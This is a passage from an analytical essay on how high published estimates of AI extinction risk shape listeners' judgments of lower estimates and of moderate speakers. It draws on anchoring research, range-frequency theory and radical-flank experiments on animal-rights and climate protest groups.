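Taken literally, the advice means that someone who believes 10 percent should say 10 percent. It counts against a middle estimate only when the speaker privately believes something worse, which Coxon alleges is common. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private. Listeners who believe him may start to hear every moderate figure as an understatement.

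### Working as a moderate

Yudkowsky suspects that the wish to sound moderate also changes what people believe. In a comment on *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, he cites two views he associates with Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. One was a 2021 forecast with a median date of 2050 for AI that matches humans in every area, and the other was Joe Carlsmith's estimate that the risk was 5 percent. Yudkowsky thinks both appealed to people because they sounded reasonable, which doesn't make an answer more likely to be true. Other commenters told him he had misdescribed a step in Carlsmith's reasoning, and he accepted the correction. He also dismissed Yampolskiy's near-certainty, which is higher than his own estimate, as the product of a fallacy.

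Buck Shlegeris, whose post he was answering, makes a different case for moderation. Shlegeris spends much of his time trying to persuade AI company staff to adopt cheap safety measures. They know the subject well, so they notice weak arguments and think less of him for making them. He can admit his doubts without losing their attention, and can see whether they do what he asks. Campaigners who speak to politicians and the public have to compete for attention, and he thinks they get much less of this correction. He adds that this doesn't prove moderates have the better overall strategy, and that he finds many radical projects exciting.

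This partly answers Soares, because a modest request to an engineer who understands the danger needn't look suspicious in the way a modest bill might. It does less to answer Lermen, whose moderates also get results, in their case the helmets.

As another commenter told Yudkowsky, people can hold moderate beliefs without following moderate strategies, and vice versa. Shlegeris describes the AI companies as "thoughtlessly lumbering towards the destruction of the world", which does not sound like a moderate belief. A person can ask for modest safety measures and still expect catastrophe, if he doubts that everyone else will agree to stop.

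### What 10 percent amounts to

Ten percent is an odd figure to call sober, and people who do may only mean that it sounds small. A 10 percent chance of killing 8 billion people comes to 800 million expected deaths. A 95 percent chance comes to 7.6 billion, but nobody would call a policy moderate because it could be expected to kill only 800 million people. Axios made a similar point by asking readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

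Lina Khan, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 percent. If by doom she meant the death of everyone, that is 1.2 billion expected deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor, who tell the story, would want a figure about a thousand times lower before calling anyone a techno-optimist. Perhaps 15 percent seemed optimistic to Khan because she had heard so many higher estimates. If so, high estimates may make a lower one sound reasonable by making the danger it describes sound bearable, which would be bad news for anyone who hoped the contrast would win support for new laws.

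The figure of 800 million deaths is only an average over possible futures, in each of which either nobody dies or everybody does. If the 10 percent is a guess, multiplying it by the world's population gives another guess, though a more frightening one. Narayanan and Kapoor note that even a 1 percent risk to billions of lives would seem to justify drastic measures, including a halt to AI development, so they want to see some basis for the number first.

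Part of the quarrel is about how great the danger really is, and research on listeners can't settle that. But the people in it also disagree about how listeners behave, on four points that research can test:

1. Numbers: whether hearing 95 percent makes a later 10 percent seem smaller and more reasonable, or mainly raises the listener's own estimate.
2. Speakers: whether listeners compare a milder speaker with the extreme one, to the milder one's advantage, or dismiss them both as doomers.
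3. Demands: whether people who have refused a ban on superintelligence become readier to accept a licensing law, or grow suspicious of people who predict extinction and ask for so little.
4. Disagreement: whether listeners who hear estimates from almost 0 to 99 percent settle somewhere in the middle, or conclude that nobody knows and ignore them all.

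## How a high number changes the way a lower number is judged

Anchoring changes a listener's own estimate, while contrast changes how she judges someone else's. Psychologists have mostly studied the two effects in separate experiments, usually with questions that matter much less to people than extinction does.

In the best-known anchoring experiment, from 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked each participant whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number that came up. Then they asked for the exact percentage. As Plous recounts in *Anchoring and Adjustment*, the median answer was 25 percent when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45 percent when it stopped at 65. The participants had no reason to think the number on the wheel was related to the United Nations, and paying them for accuracy did not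 eliminate the difference.

Jacowitz and Kahneman, in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, later proposed a way to measure such effects. Their anchoring index divides the gap between the two groups' median answers by the gap between the two anchors:

(45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20 / 55 ≈ 0.36

An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the answers differed by as much as the anchors did. Here the answers differed by a little over a third as much.

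Tversky and Kahneman's figure of 0.36 can't be applied directly to AI. It would imply that people's estimates rise by 32 points when the anchor is 99 percent instead of 10, and most of the participants had presumably never thought about their question before. But a much weaker effect could still matter. The hypothetical listener who went from 2 to 6 percent after hearing a man on the radio say 99 moved only about 4 percent of the way toward his number, yet her estimate tripled.

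The basic effect is easy to reproduce. *Anchoring effect*, a guide to demonstrating it in the classroom, calls it one of the most robust findings in psychology and recommends just 20 participants. Researchers disagree much more about why it happens and whether people who give a higher number have changed their minds.

### Estimates of nuclear war

Plous tested whether anchoring would still work on a question that people cared about and had already considered, the chance of a nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Between January 1985 and May 1987, he gave versions of a survey to more than 2,000 people. He first asked some of them whether the chance was greater or less than 1 percent, and others whether it was greater or less than 90 percent (99 in one version). A third group got no such question. Everyone then gave a best estimate as a percentage.

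In every version, people who had considered 1 percent gave lower estimates than the third group, and people who had considered 90 or 99 percent gave higher ones. It made no significant difference whether Plous asked for the chance that a war would happen or that it wouldn't. The estimates of people who knew or worried a lot about nuclear issues seemed to shift as much as everyone else's.

This is probably the closest precedent for the AI question. Nuclear war between the superpowers was also a catastrophe with no record of past cases, and people had strong feelings about it. If a 90 percent figure that nobody vouched for could raise people's estimates, one from a well-known scientist presumably can too. But Plous's chapter gives only the direction of the differences, so we can't calculate an anchoring index from it. He also measured the effect in the next question, and did not ask whether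 the people with higher estimates had become keener on arms control.

Plous suggests that politicians and other persuaders generally do best to start from an extreme position. That may be good advice for someone who only wants to raise other people's estimates, though it ignores what listeners think of a person who takes such a position. He also warns that advocates can anchor their readers on the wrong number. In 1986 a guest columnist in the New York Times argued that even a defence that stopped 99 percent of Soviet nuclear weapons might not be good enough. Plous says this gave readers the idea of a 99 percent effective defence, which was the opposite of what the columnist wanted. An AI campaigner who writes that even a 99 percent chance of survival would be too low may be making the same mistake.

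### Readers whom nobody asks to compare

Plous made his respondents compare the risk with a number before they gave their own estimates. Someone who reads Yampolskiy's 99 percent in a newspaper doesn't have to decide whether the true figure is higher or lower, and may not think about the number any further.

*A New Look at Anchoring Effects* (Wilson, Houston and colleagues, 1996) tested whether a number affects people's estimates only if they first compare it with the quantity they are estimating. In the study, 116 students drew slips of paper that either read 1,930 or let them skip a round. Some of those who drew the number compared it with the number of countries in the United Nations, and others compared it with the number of physicians and surgeons in the local phone book. All the students then guessed how many countries were in the United Nations. Those who had drawn 1,930 guessed higher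 than those who had drawn no number, even when they had compared it only with the number of physicians and surgeons.

Over five studies, Wilson and colleagues found that anchoring happens only when people pay enough attention to the number. A reader who skims past a headline may be unaffected, but the audience at the Harvard book talk sat through the whole argument for a very high risk and could easily have been affected. Warning people about anchoring did not help much, because they can't tell how far a number has moved their judgment and so don't know how much to correct.

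People who knew more about the question were less affected, perhaps because they could recall an answer instead of constructing one. Knowing more offers little protection when nobody knows the answer. Chapman and Johnson (1999), in *Anchoring, Activation, and the Construction of Values*, even found stronger anchoring in people who had first listed features of what they were about to judge. A politician's adviser who has read a lot about AI may therefore be no harder to sway than a newcomer.

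Professionals can also be anchored when making judgments in their own field. Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale had estate agents spend twenty minutes looking round a house in Tucson, Arizona, that had been valued at $135,000. The agents all got the same ten-page information packet, except for the listing price. Agents given a listing price of $119,900 valued the house at $114,204 on average, and those given $149,900 valued it at $128,754. Using these averages, the anchoring index is 14,550 / 30,000, or about 0.49, which is higher than for the wheel. Only about one agent in ten named the listing price among their top three considerations.

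A listing price, however, normally contains some information about what a house is worth, as Wilson and colleagues point out. A published estimate of AI risk might be informative too. If a reader who has never considered the question hears a computer scientist say 99 percent and raises her own estimate, she may be treating his opinion as evidence. Hinton deliberately did the same when he lowered his estimate because others disagreed with him. The experiments with random numbers suggest that her estimate would change somewhat even if she gave the scientist's opinion no weight. A survey that only recorded her estimate before and after she heard his could not separate the two causes.

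### Three explanations

Suppose the listener has gone from 2 to 6 percent. Whether she is now more worried depends on which explanation of anchoring is right.

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start at the anchor, move away from it, and stop too soon. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) describes a version in which people try values further and further from the anchor until they reach one that is plausible enough. If a listener finds anything from 1 to 15 percent plausible, she will come down from an anchor of 99 percent and stop at about 15, or go up from zero and stop at about 1. She already found both answers plausible, so she has not learned or accepted anything new. Anchors of 50 and 99 percent should have the same effect, because both bring her down to about 15. An anchor of 10 percent should have no effect, because she already finds it plausible.

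But anchors that people find plausible do have an effect, as the estate agents' valuations show. Jacowitz and Kahneman found another problem with the adjustment explanation. They asked one group for estimates without an anchor, then took a high value that only 15 percent of that group had exceeded. When they asked other people whether the true figure was above that value, many more than 15 percent said yes. These people hadn't yet given an estimate, so they had nothing to adjust. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* also rejects the idea that people move in one direction from the anchor until they stop.

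Strack and Mussweiler's *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect* gives a different explanation, called selective accessibility. To compare the risk with 99 percent, the listener has to imagine that it might be that high, and she thinks of things that would make it so. She may remember a story about an AI system that deceived its users, or decide that companies in a race will cut corners. These thoughts are still fresh when she makes her own estimate. On this account, she has partly persuaded herself, and her 6 percent expresses more worry than her 2 percent did.

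Strack and Mussweiler tested this by asking 32 students about the Brandenburg Gate in Berlin or Cologne Cathedral. Some first considered whether the gate was taller or shorter than 150 metres, and others did the same with 25 metres. When the students then estimated the same dimension, the high and low anchors produced answers 1.75 standard deviations apart. When they estimated a different dimension, such as the gate's width, the gap was 0.24. The gap should have stayed about the same if the number alone had caused it. Each condition had only eight students, but later experiments are consistent with this result. People recognised words such as "hot" and "sun" faster after considering whether Germany's average temperature was above or below a high value, and words such as "cold" and "snow" faster after considering a low one.

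If a high number affects judgment through the thoughts it brings to mind, prompting different thoughts should weaken the effect. Chapman and Johnson found that anchoring fell when they prompted people to consider how the thing they were judging differed from the anchor. Prompting them to consider similarities changed nothing, presumably because they were already doing so. A critic who answers a 99 percent estimate with specific reasons for doubt may therefore reduce its effect more than one who just calls it ridiculous.

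The third explanation, scale distortion, comes from Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon. They think an anchor changes how people use a scale, but not their impression of the thing they are judging. Someone who has just considered 2,100 pounds will give a higher weight for a giraffe than someone who has considered 800, even though both imagine a giraffe of the same size, because the larger anchor makes a pound seem like less. By the same reasoning, hearing an estimate of 99 percent makes a single percentage point seem like less, so a listener who would have said 2 percent says 6 to express the same level of worry.

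This would work like inflation. If wages and prices both double, workers are paid more but are no richer. If percentages behave the same way, a listener who has heard a high estimate gives a higher one herself and is less impressed by another person's 10 percent. Anchoring and contrast would then have the same cause, and a pollster who saw the listener's answer rise could easily mistake the change for growing concern.

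The evidence is mixed on whether anchors change how people use a scale. Mochon and Frederick reported that people's estimates of the price of a camera moved by a similar amount whether they had compared the anchor with the price of a camera or of a GPS device. That fits a change in how people use dollars. The same explanation fits the Brandenburg Gate result less well, because height and width are both measured in metres. *Anchoring without scale distortion* describes a more direct test, in which participants answered twelve questions about other values on the same scale between each anchor and the matching estimate. The original anchors still influenced the estimates, while the number participants had considered just before had little effect. If each new number changed how people used the scale, the latest one should have mattered most.

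It matters to campaigners whether anchoring affects only people's estimates or also their other opinions. Kahneman and Jack Knetsch asked some people in Toronto whether they would pay $25 to clean up some lakes, and others whether they would pay $200. The larger sum raised people's estimates of what the average resident would contribute, but not their estimates of how many residents would pay $100. Chapman and Johnson take this as a sign that anchoring effects can be shallow. But anchoring can sometimes change what people do. Daniel Cervone and Philip Peake found that arbitrary anchors changed people's predictions of how well they would do at a set of problems, and that these predictions affected how long they kept trying. Neither experiment was about politics, so they are weak evidence of how anchoring would affect support for a licensing law.

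### Figures too high to believe

An estimate of 99 percent may influence even the many listeners who find it absurd. George Quattrone and his colleagues asked people whether the Beatles had made more or fewer than 100,025 top-ten records, and whether the average temperature in San Francisco was above or below 558 degrees. According to Plous, these anchors influenced people's answers as much as plausible numbers did. Quattrone's group concluded that the effect grows as the anchor gets further from what people would otherwise have said, until it levels off.

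Their manuscript was apparently never published, since an essay on anchoring at Read the Sequences, a site that collects Yudkowsky's writings, lists it as unpublished. The essay advises anyone worried about an anchor to think of one that is clearly wrong in the opposite direction, and Plous gives similar advice. A person who wanted to resist the influence of Yudkowsky's near-certainty could therefore think briefly about LeCun's estimate of zero.

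In a study of 67 students, Strack and Mussweiler found much the same as Quattrone. Their plausible anchors were about one standard deviation from the average answer of people who had seen no anchor. Most of the implausible ones were more than ten standard deviations away, such as a length of 45,000 kilometres for the river Elbe. Answers given after high and low anchors differed by 0.17 standard deviations when the anchors were plausible and by 0.42 when they were implausible. The difference between these effects fell just short of statistical significance, so the safest conclusion is that the implausible anchors worked at least as well. The implausible anchors influenced the students even though they rejected them faster than the plausible ones, and the students then took longer to give their own answers.

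Two other papers, both published in 2001, one by Duane Wegener and colleagues and one by Mussweiler and Strack, found that moderate anchors had a stronger effect than extreme ones. If that is right, Irving's estimate of about 50 percent could raise listeners' own estimates more than Yampolskiy's 99 percent does. The results are hard to apply to probabilities, though, because a probability can't go above 100 percent, so no estimate of extinction risk can be as obviously wrong as 558 degrees is for the temperature in San Francisco. Plous's 99 percent anchor did raise estimates of the chance of nuclear war, but someone who thinks the idea of an AI catastrophe is nonsense may react differently.

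Such a person might also overcorrect. Some psychologists explain contrast effects by saying that people notice an extreme example, suspect it is influencing them and try to remove the influence. A listener who subtracts too much could end up below her original estimate, answering 1 percent because someone she considers a crank said 99. This seems unlikely to be the usual outcome, since Wilson and colleagues found that people who tried to avoid an anchor mostly corrected too little.

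### Ten percent beside 50 and 99

So far the listener has been estimating the risk herself. When she hears someone else say 10 percent, she may instead be deciding whether that is a lot. The psychologist Allen Parducci proposed a rule for judgments of this kind, called range-frequency theory. A figure seems large if it lies far up the range between the lowest and highest figures the person has in mind. It also seems large if most of the other figures are below it. With equal weight on both parts, and ranks counted from the lowest figure, the rule is:

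score = ½ × (figure − lowest) / (highest − lowest) + ½ × (rank − 1) / (number of figures − 1)

A score of 0 means that the figure seems as small as possible compared with the others the listener has heard, and 1 means that it seems as large as possible. If a listener has heard estimates of 1, 5, 10 and 20 percent, the 10 lies 9/19 of the way from the lowest to the highest (0.47), and two of the other three figures are below it (0.67). Its score is the average of these, 0.57. If she then hears 50 and 99 percent, the 10 lies only 9/98 of the way up (0.09), and two of the other five figures are below it (0.40), so its score falls to 0.25.

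| Estimates heard (%) | Range part for 10% | Rank part for 10% | Score for 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 5, 10, 20 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| 1, 5, 10, 20, 50 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| 1, 5, 10, 20, 50, 99 | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 1, 5, 10, 20, 50, 70, 80, 90, 95, 99 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| 0, 1, 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0, 1, 10, 50, 95 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

Most of the fall comes from the 50 percent estimate, which lowers the score from 0.57 to 0.34 before the 99 percent estimate is added. Replacing 99 with an even higher estimate would change almost nothing, since the range can't grow much further. But a larger number of high estimates would lower the score further by pushing 10 percent down the ranking. The last two rows show the listener from earlier who had heard only 0, 1 and 10 percent. For her, 10 percent goes from the most alarming figure possible to one that seems fairly small,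 even though it is now in the middle of the list.

Under the rule, the same drop in score that makes 10 percent sound sober also makes it harder to call intolerable. In the original group of four, 5 percent scores 0.27. After the high estimates are added, 10 percent scores 0.25, so it seems about as small as 5 percent did before. Even 20 percent, which used to be the largest figure, now scores only 0.40, less than 10 percent did at the start.

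The equal weights are an assumption, but the score falls whatever the weights. It would fall from 0.47 to 0.09 if only the range mattered, and from 0.67 to 0.40 if only the rank mattered. Whether people think in percentage points or in ratios matters more than the weights. If the step from 1 to 10 percent feels as big to someone as the step from 10 to 100, the range part has to use logarithms, and the score falls from 0.72 to 0.45. For this listener, 10 percent is close to the middle and may still sound like a serious risk.

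A speaker can also give listeners other figures for comparison. Axios used the example of a plane with a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe, which brings to mind the tiny risks people accept when they fly. If a listener adds risks of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 percent to the six estimates from 1 to 99, the score of 10 percent rises from 0.25 to about 0.36, recovering about a third of what it had lost. If she compares it only with the small risks, 10 percent returns to the top of the scale.

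### Contrast in experiments

People judge things partly by comparison with what else they have seen. *Contrast Effects in Judgments of Health Hazards* (Brewer and Chapman, 2003) describes a 1978 experiment in which Herbert Marsh and Parducci asked participants to rate behaviour on a scale from "very, very bad" to "very, very good". Everyone rated the same 27 actions, mixed with 29 others that were mostly bad, middling or good, depending on the group. People who had also seen the mostly bad actions gave the 27 better ratings. This resembles hearing a 10 percent estimate of AI catastrophe alongside a much higher one, because the thing being judged stays the same while the things around it change.

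Brewer and Chapman tested how easily contrast appears when people answer in percentages. They used the ratings of 291 students, who first rated either two or eight health hazards. These were either all very likely, such as a small paper cut or an upset stomach, or all very unlikely, such as laryngitis or frostbite. The students then rated eight hazards that an earlier group had rated near 50 percent, such as catching flu or spraining an ankle. Some students rated how likely the hazards were to happen to them in the next year, others rated how much they could control them, and some switched from one question to the other halfway.

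Students who had rated eight high hazards rated the next hazard, an ordinary one, 0.69 standard deviations lower than students who had rated eight low ones. This contrast effect appeared only when students kept to the same question, and two extreme hazards were not enough to produce it. It was gone, or too weak to detect, after students had rated one ordinary hazard, though the average difference over the remaining seven was still slightly in the same direction. Each of the main groups had only about 36 students, so the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

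Plous's respondents, by contrast, gave higher percentages after a high number. The results probably differ because Plous kept asking about the same event, while Brewer and Chapman went on to new hazards. Strack and Mussweiler got both results in one experiment. They asked students whether the average winter temperature in the Antarctic was above or below a given number, which was −20 °C for some and −50 °C for others. Those given −20 °C made warmer estimates for the Antarctic but colder ones for Hawaii. A 99 percent estimate of AI catastrophe should therefore raise a listener's own estimate of AI catastrophe. If it lowers any estimate, that estimate is more likely to be for a very different danger.

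It is less clear how many high estimates a listener has to hear before 10 percent seems small. Brewer and Chapman's result suggests that one or two bare numbers may not be enough. But they mention other studies in which a single extreme case produced contrast, usually when researchers embedded it in a detailed description. A book-length account of how everyone dies provides that detail and, like the 10 percent estimate, includes a claim about likelihood. The students showed contrast only when they rated both sets of hazards on the same question, so an estimate of a different quantity, such as the year when machines will match human workers, would probably produce less contrast.

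Timing also matters. Brewer and Chapman suspect that Marsh and Parducci's effect lasted through so many ratings only because the extreme actions kept reappearing among the others. An article that lists Yampolskiy's 99.99 percent directly above Hinton's 10 to 20 creates the same conditions, because the reader sees one right after the other. Someone who read the high estimate last week, and has judged many other things since, may feel no contrast at all. Anchoring seems to last longer, at least in the laboratory, where it persisted through twelve other questions on the same scale. So a high estimate might still raise the estimates listeners give after it has stopped making someone else's 10 percent seem low.

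## How an extreme speaker changes the way a milder speaker is judged

A listener who is told that the risk is 10 percent may trust or distrust the speaker before she thinks about the number. Most research on how an extreme speaker affects the reputation of a milder one has studied protest groups. Protesters differ from forecasters in ways that matter here, but these studies come closest to testing whether people contrast a moderate with a radical or lump the two together.

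In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) ran two online experiments with a total of 2,772 participants. Everyone read about two groups in the same movement, and only the description of the first group varied.

The first experiment described two animal rights groups. Depending on the version, the first group wanted either better conditions on factory farms or a complete end to the human use of animals. Its tactics also varied between peaceful marches and teach-ins, and blocking traffic and pouring blood and entrails over streets and meat trucks, with some activists advocating violence. The second group, People Against Cruelty to Animals, demonstrated peacefully with songs, chants and speeches.

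In the climate experiment, the first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and heating over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year. Its members either marched peacefully or damaged company property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. The second group, Global Warming Warning, educated the public, lobbied governments and held peaceful demonstrations.

Radical tactics by one group made people more supportive of a more moderate group. On animal rights, average support for the moderate group was 5.25 out of 7 after radical tactics and 5.01 after peaceful ones. On climate, it was 73.15 out of 100 after radical tactics and 69.31 after peaceful ones. Each difference is small, about 0.14 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen participant who read about radical tactics would be more supportive than one who read about peaceful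 tactics about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

Simpson and colleagues attribute the gain to contrast. After reading about stone-throwing, participants rated the moderate climate group's tactics as less radical (14.94 out of 100, against 19.14). They also identified with the group more, and people tend to support groups they identify with. But the experimenters measured these responses without controlling them, so they can't rule out that some participants identified with the group because they already supported it.

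The participants became more willing to attend the climate group's events or sign its petitions, but not more supportive of climate policy. In the other experiment, the radical tactics did not affect how likely people were to eat less meat. The radicals had improved the moderates' reputation but barely changed opinion on the wider cause. If estimates of AI risk worked in the same way, a high estimate could improve the reputation of a researcher who puts the risk at 10 percent without increasing support for a licensing law.

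### Tactics and agendas

The first group's agenda mattered much less than its tactics. In the animal rights experiment, a radical agenda made people identify more with the moderate group (P = 0.011) but had no significant effect on their support for it (P = 0.717). In the climate experiment, a radical agenda had no significant effect on any measure of the moderate group, including support (P = 0.707).

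The participants had noticed the radical agenda. Support for the first group fell from 4.46 to 2.53 when it wanted to end all human use of animals, about twice the drop that radical tactics caused. People strongly disliked the demand but gave the moderates almost no credit for not making it. Simpson and colleagues suspect that the public pays more attention to activists' actions than to their stated aims, because the actions have actually happened and groups word their agendas to look good.

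A published probability looks more like an agenda than a tactic, since it doesn't disrupt anyone's commute. Listeners may also suspect that the speaker chose the number for effect, as people did when they took Hubinger's "over 10 percent" for marketing. High estimates also tend to come with large demands. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to forbid superintelligence, a demand similar to ending fossil fuel use within a year. If estimates work like agendas, these experiments give little support to the idea that an estimate of 95 percent makes one of 10 percent seem measured.

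Estimates might produce contrast more readily than agendas. Two estimates are easy to compare because they are on the same scale. Participants in the climate experiment could not compare the groups' agendas this way, because the first group had a deadline of one year or 15 years and Global Warming Warning had none. Brewer and Chapman found contrast between health hazards only when students kept answering the same question, and estimates of 95 and 10 percent at least seem to be answers to the same question.

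Participants also saw a smaller difference between the agendas than between the tactics. On the 100-point scale in the climate experiment, they rated the radical tactics 46 points more radical than the peaceful ones, but the radical agenda only 26 points more radical than the moderate one. The radical tactics raised support for the moderate group by nearly 4 points. If contrast grows in proportion to the perceived difference, the radical agenda should have raised support by about 2 points, an effect that an experiment of this size could easily miss.

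The average support for the moderate group after each version of the first group gives a closer look:

| First group's tactics | First group's agenda | Support for moderate animal rights group (out of 7) | Support for moderate climate group (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peaceful | Moderate | 4.90 | 68.44 |
| Peaceful | Radical | 5.12 | 70.19 |
| Radical | Moderate | 5.32 | 73.52 |
| Radical | Radical | 5.17 | 72.80 |

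A scientist who calmly puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 95 percent is most like the peaceful group with a radical agenda. Support for the moderates was higher when people read about that group than when they read about one with a moderate agenda and moderate tactics. The difference was 0.22 points in one experiment and 1.75 in the other, or about 0.13 and 0.06 standard deviations. Both differences are in the direction that contrast predicts, but with roughly 280 and 410 people reading each version, either could easily be due to chance.

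Radical tactics also helped the moderates less when the first group already had a radical agenda. In the animal rights experiment, these tactics added 0.42 points to support for the moderates when the first group's agenda was moderate and 0.05 when it was radical, although this difference fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.064). Perhaps a group that already seems radical can't provide much more contrast by becoming more so. Similarly, under range-frequency theory, hearing an estimate of 50 percent already makes 10 percent seem much smaller, and hearing 99 percent instead adds little to that effect.

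Some people who warn about AI do more than publish numbers. Coxon resigned, though that is hardly comparable to throwing stones at people's cars. Radical tactics in the experiments made participants dislike the group that used them, while a person who gives up a job over a danger may well win respect. If so, he could make other people who warn about AI look less committed. That would be a different kind of contrast, and it wouldn't help them.

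### Why the experiments may exaggerate contrast

Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably favoured contrast. Participants read about one group straight after the other and answered the same questions about both, which invites comparison. With more time between the two descriptions, they might have remembered only that activists in this movement throw stones, and held that against the moderates.

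In real debates, opponents work hard to tie moderates to radicals. This is common in the AI debate, as with Marcus's label "Doomers", but nobody did it in the experiments. Simpson and colleagues expect that successful attempts would shrink the moderates' advantage and might reverse it.

The researchers found a hint in their own data that some participants may have held the stone-throwing against the moderates, even though the overall result favoured the moderates. Radical tactics made participants believe that other people would support the moderate climate group, and those who believed this tended to support it more themselves. Once the researchers statistically removed this influence, the remaining direct effect of the radical tactics on support was negative. This part of the analysis is tentative, since people may simply assume that others share their opinions.

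Another difference from the AI debate is that every participant read about two groups, a moderate one paired with either a radical one or another moderate one. Nobody read about the moderate group alone. The equivalent for AI would be to compare people who heard one speaker say 95 percent and then another say 10 percent with people who heard two speakers each say 10 percent. Hearing two people independently give 10 percent may make the figure more believable than hearing it once. Testing whether the debate would be better off without the high estimates would therefore require a group that heard only one speaker.

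### Other experiments

Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024), in *The Radical Flank*, ran similar experiments in Britain and the United States before Simpson's team published. The 485 British participants read an invented news article about two groups protesting a university's plan to offer less environmentally friendly food at its events. The main group, PlanetVeg, was peaceful. The smaller group, SuperGreens, was also peaceful in one version, but in another its members harassed people who ignored their petition and injured a security guard. Support for PlanetVeg was 4.12 out of 7 when SuperGreens was violent and 3.36 when it was peaceful, a difference of half a standard deviation.

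That is more than three times the effect Simpson and colleagues found. The explanation can't be quite the same, because the British participants rated PlanetVeg as slightly *more* extreme when its companions were violent (2.32 against 2.08), even though they supported it more. They may have liked it for staying peaceful when others didn't. Similarly, a listener might think better of someone who says 10 percent for staying calm when others say 95, but still find 10 percent alarming.

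In the American experiment, 455 participants read an article about two groups campaigning against fracking in a Utah county. Support for the peaceful group was only 0.16 standard deviations higher when the other group was violent, and the difference was not statistically significant. Among participants who already sympathised with the environmental cause, support for it rose by about half a point out of 7, but among the unsympathetic it did not change. Dasch and colleagues point out that the American article said the two groups had once been a single organisation, while the British article mentioned no shared past. This may be why the American moderates gained less support, although nobody has tested that explanation. Many people on both sides of the argument about AI estimates have worked together or for the same companies, so the American article is probably closer to their situation.

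Kane (2025), in *Replication of The Radical Flank*, repeated the British experiment with 127 Americans and found no effect (0.03 standard deviations, P = 0.86). The replication was small and self-published, but it makes an effect as large as the original, half a standard deviation, seem unlikely elsewhere.

| Experiment | People compared | Gain for moderate group (standard deviations) | Approximate 95% range |
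|---|---|---|---|
| Simpson and colleagues, animal rights | 1,116 | 0.14 | 0.02 to 0.26 |
| Simpson and colleagues, climate | 1,656 | 0.14 | 0.04 to 0.24 |
| Dasch and colleagues, Britain | 319 | 0.50 | 0.28 to 0.72 |
| Dasch and colleagues, United States | 305 | 0.16 | −0.06 to 0.38 |
| Kane, United States | 127 | 0.03 | −0.32 to 0.38 |

The ranges in the table are rough calculations from the published figures. Without the British result, the average is about 0.14, with larger experiments weighted more heavily. All five experiments used violence or intimidation to create the contrast, and only the first two separately varied what the radicals demanded.

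### Real protests

Participants in these experiments read about invented groups for a few minutes, but Social Change Lab studied a real campaign by Just Stop Oil, whose members blocked the M25 motorway around London for a week in November 2022. It surveyed the same 1,415 people before and after, asking about Just Stop Oil, the more moderate Friends of the Earth and climate policy. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth (P = 0.004) and to support it more (P = 0.007). The share who supported Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent.

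The survey had no comparison group of people who had missed the protests. The COP27 climate summit took place at the same time, and people who followed the news closely may have heard more about both the motorway protests and the climate. Social Change Lab replies that, if this explained the results, growing awareness of Just Stop Oil should also have gone with growing support for climate policy, but the relationship was slightly negative and not statistically significant. The survey also presented the radical and moderate groups side by side, as the experiments had, and Social Change Lab accepts that this could have made the contrast between them starker.

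Average support for climate policy rose between the two surveys, but Social Change Lab attributes this largely to news coverage of COP27. It also saw signs that, as people learned more about Just Stop Oil, those who identified little with Friends of the Earth tended to become less supportive of climate policy, while those who identified strongly with the group tended to become more supportive. This difference was too small to be sure of when the researchers looked only at changes between the two surveys.

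Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026), in *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, found a clearer split in Germany. They used a language model to classify 2,376 news articles and 225,121 reader comments by their attitudes to climate activists. The moderate group was Fridays for Future, which mostly held authorised demonstrations, and the radical group was Last Generation, which blocked roads and defaced buildings and artworks. Because opinions might have changed anyway, the researchers compared what followed coverage of Last Generation with what followed coverage of Fridays for Future.

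Almost all the comments came from two newspapers, the left-leaning Die Zeit and the right-leaning Die Welt. Protests by the radical group, Last Generation, seem to have helped the more moderate Fridays for Future with Die Zeit's readers and hurt it with Die Welt's. In Die Zeit, every ten articles about Last Generation in the previous month raised the odds of a more favourable comment about Fridays for Future by 7 percent, while ten articles about Fridays for Future lowered them by 10 percent. In Die Welt, the odds fell by 5 percent after coverage of Last Generation and rose by 4 percent after coverage of Fridays for Future.

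The benefit in Die Zeit did not last. Over the whole period, favourable comments there became 14 percent more likely with every hundred articles about Fridays for Future, but only 7 percent more likely with every hundred about Last Generation. The study was observational, and people who comment on news articles are an unusual sample of the public. But it is the only evidence here on how people respond to hearing about radicals for months or years, which is how followers of the AI debate have heard the high estimates. It suggests that an early advantage for moderates can wear off.

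### What the radicals lose

Radicals usually lose support themselves when their tactics help moderates. Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found in 2020 that people identified less with protesters who used extreme tactics, and supported them less as a result. Feinberg and Willer found the same effect in their later experiments with Simpson. On animal rights, radical tactics lowered support for the group that used them by 0.95 points and raised support for the moderates by 0.24, so the radicals lost about four times as much as the moderates gained.

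That would be a poor exchange for a campaigner who wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence. It makes more sense for someone who would be content with the moderates' law, or who cares only that somebody is taken seriously. But the figures are for tactics rather than risk estimates, so the number of listeners a speaker loses by saying 95 percent may be very different.

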